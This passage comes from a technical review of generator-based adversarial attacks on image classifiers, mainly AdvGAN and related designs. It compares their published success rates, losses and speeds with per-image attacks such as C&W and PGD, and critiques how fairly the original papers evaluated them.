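In the example, the attacker submits the image with d = 0.05. The substitute gives both classes a probability of 0.5, but the black-box classifier returns 0.6 and 0.4, a margin of about 0.4. If the substitute remains linear in d and learns to match both this output and the one for the original image, its margin becomes 0.8 − 8d. The next round of training then moves the generator to d = 0.1, where the attack succeeds on both models. A real substitute needs many rounds because correcting it on one set of images changes the generator,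 which then produces different images.

The improvement was large. The table gives the attack success rates that Xiao and colleagues report for three MNIST classifiers, A to C, and two CIFAR-10 classifiers.

| Generator trained on | MNIST A | MNIST B | MNIST C | CIFAR-10 ResNet | CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 97.9% | 97.1% | 98.3% | 94.7% | 99.3% |
| Dynamic substitute | 93.4% | 90.1% | 94.0% | 78.5% | 81.8% |
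| Fixed substitute | 30.7% | 66.6% | 87.3% | 10.3% | 13.3% |

The fixed substitute did best against model C, whose architecture it shared. This probably explains much of the difference, since models with the same structure tend to make similar mistakes. An attacker who guesses the architecture correctly may therefore gain little from the dynamic version. The gain was about 7 percentage points for model C and 63 for model A.

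The text of the paper gives the attack success rate with the fixed substitute as 30% on MNIST, but that is the result for model A alone. It gives the rate for the dynamic version on CIFAR-10 as 80%, slightly above the 78.5% for the ResNet.

The attack using the fixed substitute may have failed almost completely on CIFAR-10. If a balanced ten-class test set includes images that already belong to the target class, an attack that changes nothing will appear to succeed on about 10% of the images. Xiao and colleagues do not say whether they excluded such images, as any evaluation of a targeted generator should.

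Karantonis's reimplementation has no substitute model, and its black-box attack left an ordinary MNIST classifier with 85.49% accuracy. Karantonis thinks the missing substitute explains much of the gap between these results and the paper's.

AdvGAN's black-box attack still depends on transfer in one sense, although Xiao and colleagues describe it as not doing so. The generator's gradients come from the substitute, and the resulting examples have to work on a different model. The dynamic version improves transfer by training the substitute on the kind of image the generator produces, and it avoids relying on a model trained independently of the black-box classifier.

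This approach requires more queries because each round needs the black-box classifier's outputs for a new set of perturbed images. The paper does not report the total. For example, refreshing the outputs for 10,000 images in each of 50 rounds would take 500,000 queries, plus 10,000 for the originals. A service that limits or monitors queries could make this impractical. After training, the generator can attack new images without queries.

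The data requirements are also unclear. The paper first states that the substitute's training images do not overlap with the black-box classifier's, but in the experiments it describes them as separate from AdvGAN's training images. Only the first condition ensures that the attacker has no access to the classifier's training data.

### How training goes wrong

Before a full run, it helps to train the generator on a single batch with α = 0, a large b and no limit on individual pixels. The generator then only has to fool the classifier on a few images, and it should succeed on nearly all of them. If it does not, the code probably has an error that tuning α and β will not fix. Once it succeeds, the user can restore the limits and the discriminator one at a time.

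The following signs are useful during a full run.

| What the log shows | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbations shrink to almost nothing and the attack loss barely falls | The other terms outweigh the attack, or the loss uses probabilities | Check for a softmax, then lower α or β |
| The attack succeeds, but lengths stay far above b | β is too small for this classifier's logits | Raise β |
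| D stays near 1 on originals and near 0 on perturbed images | D learns much faster than the generator | Update D less often or lower its learning rate |
| Success falls sharply after clipping | Training did not apply the final limits | Clip during training too |
| Success is much lower on new images than on training images | The generator has overfitted | Use more training images or a smaller generator |
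| All images get nearly the same perturbation | The generator barely uses its input | Lower b and compare with one shared perturbation |

A discriminator that outputs about 0.5 for every image is harder to interpret. The generator's discriminator term is then about 0.25, and D's own loss is about 0.5. This would happen if the perturbed images had become indistinguishable from the originals, but it could also happen if the discriminator had learned nothing. To tell the two apart, the user can give D some images with obvious random noise, which a working discriminator should usually score lower than the originals.

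A generator that produces nearly the same perturbation for every image may still have a high success rate, especially under a loose limit such as 0.3 on MNIST. The simplest check is to add one image's perturbation to other images. If it works about as well as the perturbations generated for those images, the generator has learned a single perturbation for the whole dataset, and training a network to produce it was unnecessary.

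The generator's last layer can also restrict the attack. If that layer is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the generator can brighten pixels but not darken them, so it cannot erase part of a white pen stroke. This problem shows up as a perturbation whose smallest value is exactly zero on every image.

Input scaling causes errors that are harder to notice. Many image networks take values from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, which doubles the range. A limit of 0.3 on the wider scale equals 0.15 on the usual one, so the generator can change each pixel by only half the intended amount and looks weaker than it is. An L2 limit needs the same conversion.

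Xiao and colleagues report that AdvGAN attacked Inception v3 with 100% success on 100 large photographs, with no pixel value changing by more than 0.01. In Karantonis's reimplementation, with the same limit, the classifier's accuracy fell only from about 95% to 70%. Karantonis suspects that Xiao and colleagues either trained the generator on additional ImageNet images or trained their own copy of Inception v3 on the smaller competition dataset. The unpublished values of α, β and b could also explain part of the difference.

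## Choosing the generator's input, target and loss

AdvGAN is one of several attack generators published between 2017 and 2020. Anyone who builds one has to decide what input the generator takes, whether one network handles one target class or all of them, whether it outputs a perturbation or a complete image, and which loss to train it with. The published designs differ on all four points, and most do not use the C&W loss.

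### Random noise as the input

A generator that receives only random noise has no information about the image, so it has to produce a universal perturbation, one that works on any image. A universal perturbation usually has to be larger than one made for a single image, as in the two-pixel example, but the attacker can prepare it in advance and add it to each new image.

In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, Hayes and Danezis (2017) trained such a generator and called it a universal adversarial network (UAN). It turns 100 random numbers into a perturbation, which the attack scales to a permitted size. Training starts with a small perturbation, such as a tenth of the limit, and enlarges it whenever the loss stops falling.

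The main baseline was an earlier iterative method that goes through the images one at a time and adjusts a single perturbation whenever it fails. The table gives the classifiers' error rates on images that the generator did not train on. The perturbation could be at most 4% as large as the image under each distance, which for L∞ is about 10 of 255 levels.

| Classifier | L∞: UAN | L∞: iterative | L2: UAN | L2: iterative |
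|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 66.6% | 57.2% | 69.5% | 67.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 85.1% | 76.0% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 75.0% | 67.9% | 75.9% | 76.7% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 84.6% | 82.3% | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 88.1% | 87.9% | 91.4% | 90.1% |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 77.1% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 77.1% |

Hayes and Danezis write that their method consistently beat the baseline. That is true under L∞, but under L2 the baseline did better on four of the six classifiers. Both methods attacked the same classifiers under the same limits, so this is one of the fairer comparisons in the field.

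The random input makes the perturbations more varied but apparently doesn't make the attack stronger. When Hayes and Danezis trained the generator on one fixed noise vector, the CIFAR-10 error rates were 66.1%, 85.9% and 76.0%, almost the same as those in the table. With a fixed input, training the network is just an indirect way of optimising a single perturbation.

A universal generator also needs little data. When trained on a fifth of the training set, it fooled ResNet-101 on 80.2% of the CIFAR-10 validation images. With only 50 training images, it fooled the classifier on 17.1%, though the classifier gets about 6% wrong without an attack.

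*NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017) trains a generator specifically to produce varied perturbations. The generator takes ten random numbers as input, and its loss has a second term that is lower when two different perturbations of the same image lead to different classifier outputs. The last layer limits every value of the perturbation to 10 of 255 levels, so the loss needs no penalty on size.

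On ImageNet, Mopuri and colleagues compared NAG with published results for the same iterative baseline, using six classifiers. When perturbations were used against the classifier they were made for, NAG changed the label on 88% of images on average and the baseline on 84%. NAG's advantage was larger when the perturbations had to transfer to a different classifier, where the averages were 63% and 52%.

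Hayes and Danezis compared their ImageNet results with NAG's. The UAN scored higher on VGG-19 (84.6% against 83.8%) but lower on Inception v1 (80.9% against 90.4%). Both methods were tested under the same L∞ limit but with different training and test images, so the figures do not show which design is better.

### The image or the classifier's features as the input

A generator that receives the image can adapt its perturbation to it. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained generators of this kind before AdvGAN. (*Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) later used one framework for both universal and image-dependent attacks, each with or without a target class.)

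An adversarial transformation network (ATN) is trained to alter an image so that the classifier ranks the target class first and keeps the other classes in their original order. Training computes the desired output from the classifier's probabilities for the original image, by setting the target's value to 1.5 times the highest probability and rescaling the list to sum to one. If the probabilities are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 and the third class is the target, the third value becomes 1.35, and rescaling gives 0.39, 0.03 and 0.58. The loss is the distance between this desired output and the classifier's output for the altered image, plus a weight β times the distance between the original and altered images.

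The perturbation had no fixed limit, so the success rate depended on β. On MNIST, lowering β from 0.010 to 0.001 raised the success rate of the strongest of three designs from 69.1% to 95.9%, but made the digits look less like the originals. Neither success rate is comparable with AdvGAN's results under an L∞ limit of 0.3.

The perturbations were also specific to one classifier. The examples succeeded on 82.5% of images against the classifier used in training, but on only 8% to 29% against four others. Baluja and Fischer then trained a generator against three classifiers at once. On the two classifiers left out of training, the success rate rose from 15.7% to 34.7% for one and from 28.9% to 64.1% for the other.

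A generator can receive the image as input and still make little use of it. On ImageNet, for example, one of the larger networks learned to add nearly the same faint soccer ball to every photograph when "soccer ball" was the target class.

A third possible input is the classifier's internal response to the image. Baluja and Fischer also gave the generator the activations of the classifier's second-to-last layer along with the image. At β = 0.005, this changed the success rates of the three designs from 84.1% to 81.4%, from 77.7% to 78.9% and from 82.5% to 81.0%. The extra input mainly helped keep the original class in second place.

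In *AdvGAN++*, Mangla, Jandial and colleagues (2019) replaced the image in the generator's input with random noise and the features output by the classifier's last convolutional layer. The generator produces a complete image. They argue that features are easier to attack than pixels, and that the generator needs less computation because it no longer has to encode the image.

Mangla and colleagues report higher success rates for AdvGAN++ than for AdvGAN on all three classifiers: 98.4% against 97.9% on MNIST, and 97.2% against 94.7% and 99.92% against 99.3% on CIFAR-10. But AdvGAN++ is untargeted, while the AdvGAN figures are for targeted attacks, which are harder. The 97.9% also comes from a different MNIST classifier. On the classifier that Mangla and colleagues used, Xiao and colleagues had reported 98.3% for AdvGAN, so the gap on MNIST is only 0.1 points. The AdvGAN++ paper also doesn't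 give the size limit for its examples.

Using features also requires the attacker to run most of the classifier on every new image, so AdvGAN++, unlike AdvGAN, is not a semi-whitebox attack. The image is the better default input because of this requirement and the small effect that Baluja and Fischer measured.

### One generator per class or one for all classes

Baluja and Fischer trained a separate ATN for each of the ten digits and applied all ten to each of 1,000 test images. Each ATN succeeded on about 82% of images on average, but all ten succeeded on only 283 images. An average success rate therefore doesn't show whether an attacker can reach every target class for a given image.

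In *AI-GAN*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2020) trained one generator that takes both the image and the target class as input. They picked a random target class for each image during training. The discriminator tries to tell perturbed images from real ones and to classify the perturbed images correctly. It also trains on additional adversarial examples from a conventional attack, to make it harder for the generator to fool.

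The AI-GAN and AdvGAN attacks are both targeted, and their papers use the same classifier architectures and the same L∞ limits (0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10).

| Classifier | AdvGAN | AI-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 97.9% | 99.1% |
| MNIST, model C | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 94.7% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34 | 99.3% | 95.8% |

The AdvGAN column uses the figures from Xiao and colleagues. Bai and colleagues appear to have swapped AdvGAN's two CIFAR-10 figures in their comparison, which makes AI-GAN look 3.9 points worse on the ResNet and 1.1 points better on the Wide ResNet. With the figures swapped back, AI-GAN is slightly ahead on the ResNet and 3.5 points behind on the Wide ResNet. Each group probably trained its own copies of the classifiers, so differences of a point or less mean little.

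AI-GAN's main advantage is that it needs only one training run. In the earlier break-even calculation, nine targets required nine generators. If one generator covers all nine and takes no longer to train than each of those did, it becomes faster than the per-image search after a ninth as many images. The saving grows with the number of classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a single AI-GAN generator averaged 87.8% success over all targets, but Bai and colleagues give no baseline for that dataset.

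A generator's success rate can vary by target class. On the Wide ResNet, AI-GAN's rate ranged from 88.9% for the hardest class to 98.9% for the easiest. Testers who use this type of generator should report the rate for each class separately.

### A perturbation or a whole image

A generator that outputs a perturbation only has to learn the change, because the perturbation is added to the original image. A generator that outputs a whole image also has to reproduce the parts that should stay the same, and any errors there count towards the distance from the original.

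Baluja and Fischer tried both designs on ImageNet against Inception ResNet v2, with four target classes and five networks for each. The networks that redrew the whole image fooled the classifier more often, but they blurred edges, and some left a checkerboard pattern. The networks that output a perturbation preserved more of the photograph but concentrated their changes in a small region, often along an edge or in a corner. The two designs were not held to the same limit on distance from the original image, so the higher success rate may partly reflect larger changes.

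*AT-GAN* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) gives its generator random noise and a class label instead of an original image. The generator is trained in two stages to produce a new image of that class that the classifier gets wrong.

1. Train an ordinary generative adversarial network to draw realistic images of a requested class.
2. Copy its generator and train the copy so that the classifier gives its images the target label, while each image stays close to what the first generator draws from the same noise.

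AT-GAN's reported success rates against defended classifiers are much higher than PGD's. On an MNIST network trained on PGD examples, AT-GAN succeeded 91.4% of the time and PGD 5.9%. On a similarly trained network that classifies faces as male or female, the rates were 99.6% and 11.4%.

These figures do not show that AT-GAN is a stronger attack in the usual sense, because PGD had to stay within a fixed distance of a real test image and the defence was trained for that limit. AT-GAN has no original image, so there is no distance to limit and no robust accuracy to calculate. Its success rate is also accurate only if each image shows the requested class. If the generator is asked for a 4 but draws what looks like a 9, and the classifier labels it 9, the attack counts as a success although the classifier may be right. Wang and colleagues mark some of their own sample images as unrealistic.

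AT-GAN tests whether a classifier makes mistakes on new images that look ordinary. A generator that outputs a perturbation is better for measuring robustness to small changes.

### The attack losses side by side

The next table lists the part of each loss that is meant to fool the classifier. As before, y is the correct class, t is the target class, F is a probability, Z is a logit, and [u]⁺ is u if u is positive and 0 otherwise. The subscript o marks the highest-scoring class other than y or t, whichever the loss uses.

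The last two columns give the size of the loss's slope with respect to the target's logit or, for an untargeted loss, the correct class's logit. The logits (12, 2, 0) are for an image that the classifier confidently and correctly assigns to the first class. The logits (4, 7, 0) are for the same image after a successful attack towards the second class.

| Method | Attack loss | Slope at (12, 2, 0) | Slope at (4, 7, 0) |
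|---|---|---|---|
| ATN | squared distance between F and the reordered list | 0.0001 | 0.06, in the opposite direction |
| UAN, untargeted | [log Fᵧ − log Fₒ]⁺ | 1 | 0 |
| UAN, targeted | [log Fₒ − log Fₜ]⁺ | 1 | 0 |
| NAG | −log(1 − Fᵧ) | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| AdvGAN | [Zₒ − Zₜ]⁺ | 1 | 0 |
| AdvGAN++ | Fᵧ | 0.00005 | 0.05 |
| AI-GAN | −log Fₜ | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| AT-GAN | −log Fₜ | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The AdvGAN row assumes that the loss takes logits. The UAN and AdvGAN rows use κ = 0, as both papers did.

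The UAN loss looks different from the C&W loss but is mathematically the same. The logarithm of a softmax probability is the logit minus a term S, the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentials. S is the same for every class, so it cancels:

log Fₒ − log Fₜ = (Zₒ − S) − (Zₜ − S) = Zₒ − Zₜ.

For the logits (12, 2, 0), the two log-probabilities are about −0.00005 and −10.00005. They differ by 10, which is the logit margin. Hayes and Danezis credit the loss to Carlini and Wagner. They say they added the logarithm because one class usually dominates the probabilities. However, their procedure converts logits to probabilities before taking logarithms, which risks the rounding to zero described earlier. If the classifier provides logits, subtracting them directly is safer.

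NAG reaches nearly the same loss by another route. Its formula can be rewritten as

−log(1 − Fᵧ) = softplus(Zᵧ − R),

where R is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the wrong classes' logits. R is never below the highest wrong logit and is usually close to it. NAG's loss is therefore close to an untargeted version of f7, the smooth margin that Carlini and Wagner tested, apart from a constant. Unlike the UAN loss, it continues to push slightly after the label has changed. Mopuri and colleagues derive it from the aim of reducing the classifier's confidence and do not present it as a C&W loss.

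AI-GAN and AT-GAN use targeted cross-entropy, which keeps a strong gradient on confidently labelled images.

AdvGAN++ replaces AdvGAN's loss with the correct class's probability, which has almost no gradient on images the classifier is confident about. It still succeeded on more than 97% of images, possibly because its generator produces whole images. The first ones are probably so poor that the classifier is not confident about them, which leaves a usable gradient. A generator that starts with very small perturbations would not have that advantage.

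The ATN loss has a weak slope on confident images too. After a successful attack, it can pull the target's probability back down, because in this example it aims for 0.6 and the attack has reached 0.95. This discourages larger changes than necessary. AdvGAN's ablation does not measure how well ATNs work, because the version that resembles Baluja and Fischer's objective shares only the distance penalty and keeps AdvGAN's own attack loss.

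Of these designs, only the UAN and AdvGAN use the C&W objective. None of the papers trains the same generator with both the C&W margin loss and cross-entropy, so the choice between them is based on their gradients rather than a direct comparison.

### Whether AdvGAN was the first to use the C&W loss

Baluja and Fischer published an attack generator in March 2017, before AdvGAN. It is harder to determine whether AdvGAN was the first to be trained on the C&W loss.

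The earliest dated record of AdvGAN is an entry on the leaderboard of a public contest to attack a robust digit classifier. *mnist challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) dates the entry to 25 September 2017 but does not list its loss. The contest's own code offered the C&W loss as an option, and attacks using it had been on the leaderboard since June, so the AdvGAN entry could easily have used it too. A blog summary, feedforward's *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2017), reports that the paper was under review for a conference by 8 December. The preprint, which states the loss, followed in January 2018.

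The record for the UAN preprint dates its first version to August 2017, which would make it earlier than AdvGAN. But Hayes and Danezis write in an appendix that their first version appeared 12 hours after *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, a preprint from December 2017. The two dates can both be right only if the August version described a different attack.

The two groups therefore seem to have adopted the loss independently, within a few months of each other. If the UAN dates from December, AdvGAN has the earlier contest result, but that result does not show which loss AdvGAN used. It is safer to say that AdvGAN was the first of these designs to combine the C&W loss with a generator that receives the image.

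### Generators tested on defended classifiers

Mangla et al. and Bai et al. also tested their generators on classifiers with adversarial training. Both trained the generator against an undefended classifier, then tested the finished examples on the defended one. These tests measure transfer and don't show how well the defence withstands a generator trained against it.

AdvGAN++ succeeded on 20% to 28% of images against three defended MNIST classifiers, compared with 13% to 19% for AdvGAN. Against the CIFAR-10 classifiers with PGD-based training, AI-GAN succeeded on 9.6% and 9.9% of images, compared with 9.3% and 9.0% for AdvGAN. A targeted attack can score roughly 10% without changing the images, so the CIFAR-10 results may not show any real attack.

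The AdvGAN baselines also differ between the two papers. For a ResNet-32 trained on FGSM examples, Mangla and colleagues report an AdvGAN success rate of 16.0%, while Bai and colleagues report 10.2%. For one MNIST classifier, both papers list 13.5% and 12.6% for the same two defences, but they swap which defence has which figure.

Hayes and Danezis ran a more informative test on a CIFAR-10 classifier. They trained a UAN, retrained the classifier on its examples, trained a new UAN against the retrained classifier, and continued for 20 rounds. After each retraining, the classifier correctly labelled nearly all the examples from the previous generator, so testing with that generator alone would have made retraining look like an almost complete defence. But each new generator still produced perturbations that fooled the classifier, and the attack success rate fell by only 25% from the first round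 to the last.

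## Comparing the generator with the search per image

Xiao and colleagues report that AdvGAN is far faster than the C&W attack and that its examples succeed more often against defended classifiers. AdvGAN is faster once its generator has been trained, but the published figures exaggerate the difference. The success rates come from a test that put the C&W attack at a disadvantage.

### The reported speeds

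Xiao and colleagues report that generating 1,000 adversarial examples takes less than 0.01 seconds with AdvGAN, 0.06 seconds with FGSM and more than three hours with "Opt.", their label for optimisation-based attacks such as C&W. They mention that AdvGAN needs extra time for training, but they don't include it in the comparison or say how long it took.

Three hours for 1,000 examples is about 11 seconds each. The C&W runs timed earlier took about one to two seconds per image on MNIST and CIFAR-10, partly because they were untargeted and stopped early. Xiao and colleagues may also have attacked images one at a time or in small batches, but they don't report the batch size or hardware.

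C&W is also the wrong baseline for a speed test, because it searches for the smallest perturbation, while AdvGAN and PGD only have to keep the perturbation within a limit. *Towards Efficiently Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in IoT Systems* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), a longer paper on AI-GAN, lists the same times for FGSM, C&W and AdvGAN and adds a time for PGD of 0.7 seconds per 1,000 images. At that speed, and on comparable hardware, a generator that takes one hour to train saves time over PGD only after about 5.2 million images.

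Later generators take more than an hour to train. According to *S4ST* (2024), a generator called M3D needed ten hours on an RTX 4090 card to reach 60% success for a single ImageNet target class. A per-image attack that simply rescales the image during the search did about as well in 40 minutes.

### The results on defended classifiers

Xiao and colleagues tested each attack against three kinds of adversarial training. The first uses FGSM examples, the second adds FGSM examples made on other networks (ensemble training), and the third uses PGD examples. Each cell gives the success rates of FGSM, C&W and AdvGAN as percentages.

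| Classifier | FGSM training | Ensemble training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 4.3 / 4.6 / 8.0 | 1.6 / 4.2 / 6.3 | 4.4 / 2.96 / 5.6 |
| MNIST B | 6.0 / 4.5 / 7.2 | 2.7 / 3.18 / 5.8 | 9.0 / 3.0 / 6.6 |
| MNIST C | 2.7 / 2.95 / 18.7 | 1.6 / 2.2 / 13.5 | 1.6 / 1.9 / 12.6 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 13.10 / 11.9 / 16.03 | 10.00 / 10.3 / 14.32 | 22.8 / 21.4 / 29.47 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet | 5.04 / 7.61 / 14.26 | 4.65 / 8.43 / 13.94 | 14.9 / 13.90 / 20.75 |

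AdvGAN has a higher success rate than C&W in all 15 cases, by 11 to 16 percentage points on model C and 2 to 4 points on models A and B. It also beats FGSM in 14 cases. The exception is model B with PGD training, where FGSM succeeds on 9.0% of images and AdvGAN on 6.6%. Xiao and colleagues overlook this exception when they write that AdvGAN's rates are higher than those of both other attacks.

Some of these successes may be images that the classifier would have got wrong without an attack. Xiao and colleagues don't report how often the defended classifiers get unmodified images wrong, or whether any wrong label counts as a success. A PGD-trained Wide ResNet that Mądry and colleagues built for CIFAR-10 got 12.7% of unmodified images wrong. If the one in the table was similar and any wrong label counts, C&W added about one percentage point to the error and AdvGAN about eight. This could also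 explain why, on CIFAR-10, all three attacks score highest against PGD training, which is the strongest of the three defences but tends to lower accuracy on unmodified images.

Bai and colleagues reprint most of the MNIST figures and add PGD. PGD has a higher success rate than AdvGAN under all three defences on model A, and a lower one under all three on model C. Under FGSM training, for example, the rates are 20.59% for PGD and 8.00% for AdvGAN on model A, and 10.67% and 18.70% on model C. PGD was probably weaker than it should have been, because Bai and colleagues describe 20 steps of 2/255, which can move a pixel by at most 0.157 from its starting value, about half of the 0.3 allowed.

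Their CIFAR-10 results are harder to use. Besides the mismatched AdvGAN figures noted earlier, they list 0.02% for C&W against the PGD-trained ResNet, which is lower than an attack that did nothing would probably score. Their formula for the C&W loss also uses probabilities instead of logits, and if their code did too, it ran a crippled version of the attack. (The same paper's implementation notes state that AI-GAN's generator trained on the C&W loss with κ = 0, although its formulas give cross-entropy.)

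### Why the test measures transfer

Xiao and colleagues generated every example on an undefended classifier and then tested it on a defended one with the same architecture. They acknowledge that this is a weaker threat model, in which the attacker doesn't know about the defence. Their test therefore measures only transfer, like the defence tests of AdvGAN++ and AI-GAN.

A transfer test can make a network look far more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 50.0% accuracy against seven steps of PGD using its own gradients, but 86.0% when the attack used gradients from an undefended version of the network.

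Both methods used κ = 0, which hurts the C&W attack much more than AdvGAN. C&W minimises distance, so with κ = 0 it stops just past the undefended network's decision boundary, where its examples transfer worst. AdvGAN's loss also stops pushing the image at the boundary, but it penalises only perturbations whose norm exceeds the allowance b, so the image can end up further past the boundary.

For example, the two-pixel classifier from earlier has a margin of 0.8 − 8d, so the attack succeeds at d = 0.1. Suppose a defended version has a margin of 0.96 − 8d and needs d = 0.12. The C&W attack on the undefended version stops at d = 0.1, so its example fails on the defended one. A generator with b = 0.2 is not penalized until d exceeds 0.141, so its example may well succeed. With κ = 0.4, the C&W attack would have continued to d = 0.15 and also succeeded.

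Giving both methods the same L∞ limit doesn't remove this imbalance. In the original C&W experiments, the L∞ version needed an average change of 0.16 for random MNIST targets and 0.013 for CIFAR-10, about half of what Xiao and colleagues allowed. An attack that minimises distance doesn't use the rest of the allowed change.

The AdvGAN paper's black-box comparison is also unbalanced. The FGSM and C&W examples were made on model A and tested on defended versions of model B, while AdvGAN was trained on a substitute that had learned from model B's outputs. On the PGD-trained version, AdvGAN succeeded on 12.2% of images and C&W on 2.5%. Some of that lead came from querying model B, and running C&W on the same substitute would have shown how much.

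A fair test would differ from this one in several ways:

- Both methods attack the defended classifier directly, which means training the generator on it.
- Both work under the same L∞ limit and are free to use all of it. If the test is about transfer, the C&W attack gets a higher κ.
- The paper reports the error on unmodified images and counts successes in the same way for every attack.
- The search gets several starting points, and the generator's time includes training.

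### What a higher κ would have changed

An adversarially trained network is much harder to fool with high-κ examples than the undefended and distilled networks tested earlier. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) ran the C&W L2 attack on undefended networks and tested the resulting examples on a PGD-trained MNIST classifier. They dropped the usual L∞ limit of 0.3 because they doubted that L∞ measures what people see. The table gives targeted success rates, with the average L∞ distance of the successful examples.

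| κ | Made on one network | L∞ distance | Made on three networks at once | L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.19 | 1.1% | 0.55 |
| 30 | 4.8% | 0.69 | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| 50 | 51.5% | 0.91 | 92.9% | 0.99 |
| 70 | 75.8% | 0.99 | 34.8% | 0.99 |

Raising κ works, but only by turning some pixels almost completely from black to white or from white to black. The only setting with an average below 0.3 succeeded on one image in a thousand. The drop at κ = 70 probably means the search could no longer reach such a large margin on all three networks. So κ = 0 was a handicap in Xiao and colleagues' test, but a higher κ in the plain L2 attack would have exceeded their limit.

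The alternative is to use the C&W loss in PGD, which keeps every perturbation within the limit. When Mądry and colleagues did this on MNIST, κ made little difference to the accuracy of their defended network. The network kept 97.0% accuracy at κ = 0 and 96.4% at κ = 50 on examples made with a separately trained copy of it. On examples made with the network itself, the figures were 94.0% and 93.9%.

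Results on other networks are mixed. *TREND* (2020) confirms that C&W examples transfer poorly at κ = 0 and better at κ = 30, though the higher κ also moves them further from the original images. On 18 ImageNet classifiers, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found that a higher κ improved transfer only slightly and lowered the attack's success on the network it was made for. Examples from iterative FGSM still transferred much better. A fixed-budget attack would be a better starting point for transferable examples than C&W with a high κ.

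### Later tests under equal limits

Several later papers compare generators with per-image attacks under the same L∞ limit, but they use newer methods than AdvGAN and C&W and test transfer between ImageNet classifiers. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2024) propose a per-image attack in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, so they had a reason to favour per-image attacks. They made targeted examples on a ResNet-50 and tested them on three other networks. TTP is a generator with one network per target class, and C-GSP is a single generator for all ten test targets. The first two rows are per-image attacks with 170 steps each, including Zeng and colleagues' own refinement.

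| Attack | Average success, limit 16/255 | Average success, limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the target's logit | 59.1% | 30.6% |
| Also suppress other likely classes | 60.9% | 33.0% |
| TTP | 64.9% | 29.5% |
| C-GSP | 51.5% | 6.3% |

TTP does better at the larger perturbation limit, but only because of one target network, Inception v3, where it reached 39.8% and the best per-image attack reached 24.4%. At the smaller limit, the per-image attacks do slightly better. Zeng and colleagues think this is because the generators rely on drawing recognisable features of the target class, which takes a large perturbation. In a similar test, *Everywhere Attack* (2025) reports 59.8% for TTP and 53.9% for a per-image attack on the target's logit. Neither paper could test TTP on all 1,000 classes, because it needs a separate generator for each class and source network, or 4,000 generators for four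 source networks.

Papers that propose generators report larger advantages over per-image attacks. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports that its generator beat a strong per-image attack by an average of 46.6 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet networks and 86.5 points on adversarially trained ones. The second figure can be right only if the per-image attack fooled those networks on 13.5% of images or fewer. *FACL-Attack* (2024) also reports that its generator outperformed per-image attacks that took 100 steps under a perturbation limit of 10/255.

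Stopping the search too early can produce such leads. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes work from 2021 which found that earlier work had run targeted per-image attacks for only a few steps. With enough steps and a loss that just raises the target's logit, these attacks were competitive with the best methods of the time. This doesn't explain every result, since 100 steps is reasonable for an untargeted attack, and generators seem to have an advantage in some transfer settings.

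### The MNIST challenge

The public contest mentioned earlier gives a cleaner comparison, because every attack was tested on the same network under the same rules. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an MNIST classifier on PGD examples and kept its weights secret. Contestants submitted perturbed copies of all 10,000 test images, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3, and the organisers measured the classifier's accuracy on them.

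AdvGAN finished first on this black-box leaderboard, leaving 92.76% accuracy. The runner-up ran PGD on three separately trained copies of the defended network and left 93.54%, a difference of 78 images out of 10,000. Both attacks did much better than PGD run on the public undefended network, which left 96.81%. Contestants couldn't query the secret network freely, so AdvGAN's entry presumably relied on transfer from another model, but Xiao and colleagues don't say which.

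"Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks" reports that AdvGAN reduced accuracy to 88.93% in a white-box attack, but this figure comes from a network that the contest organisers had released for practice. The contest's white-box leaderboard, which opened in November 2017, used the formerly secret network.

| Attack | Accuracy, public network | Accuracy, released secret network |
|---|---|---|
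| FGSM, cross-entropy | 95.23% | 96.36% |
| FGSM, C&W loss | 96.29% | 96.40% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 93.66% | 92.52% |
| PGD, C&W loss | 93.79% | 93.04% |
| PGD, cross-entropy, 50 restarts | | 89.62% |
| PGD, C&W loss, 50 restarts | | 89.71% |
| "Opt.", C&W loss | 91.69% | |
| AdvGAN | 88.93% | |
| Best later attack (2021) | | 88.00% |

AdvGAN and PGD with 50 restarts were tested on different networks, so AdvGAN's slightly better result (88.93% accuracy) may not mean that it is the stronger attack. AdvGAN left 0.7 to 0.8 points less accuracy than PGD, but changing the network made a larger difference for FGSM with cross-entropy, which left 1.1 points less accuracy on the public network than on the secret one.

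The public column is still the best evidence for AdvGAN. All its attacks had access to the defended network and worked under the same limit. AdvGAN beat the optimisation-based attack by 2.8 points and PGD by 4.7, with one output per image. This fits the earlier argument that a generator can succeed where a search on a single image gets stuck.

More starting points would probably have closed the gap. On the secret network, 50 restarts lowered the accuracy under PGD by 2.9 points with the cross-entropy loss and 3.3 with the C&W loss. On the MNIST network in Mądry and colleagues' paper, using 20 starts instead of one lowered accuracy from 91.8% to 89.3% at 100 steps. Increasing the steps from 40 to 100 with a single start lowered it by only 1.4 points. Xiao and colleagues don't state how many steps or restarts they used for the attacks they compared with AdvGAN.

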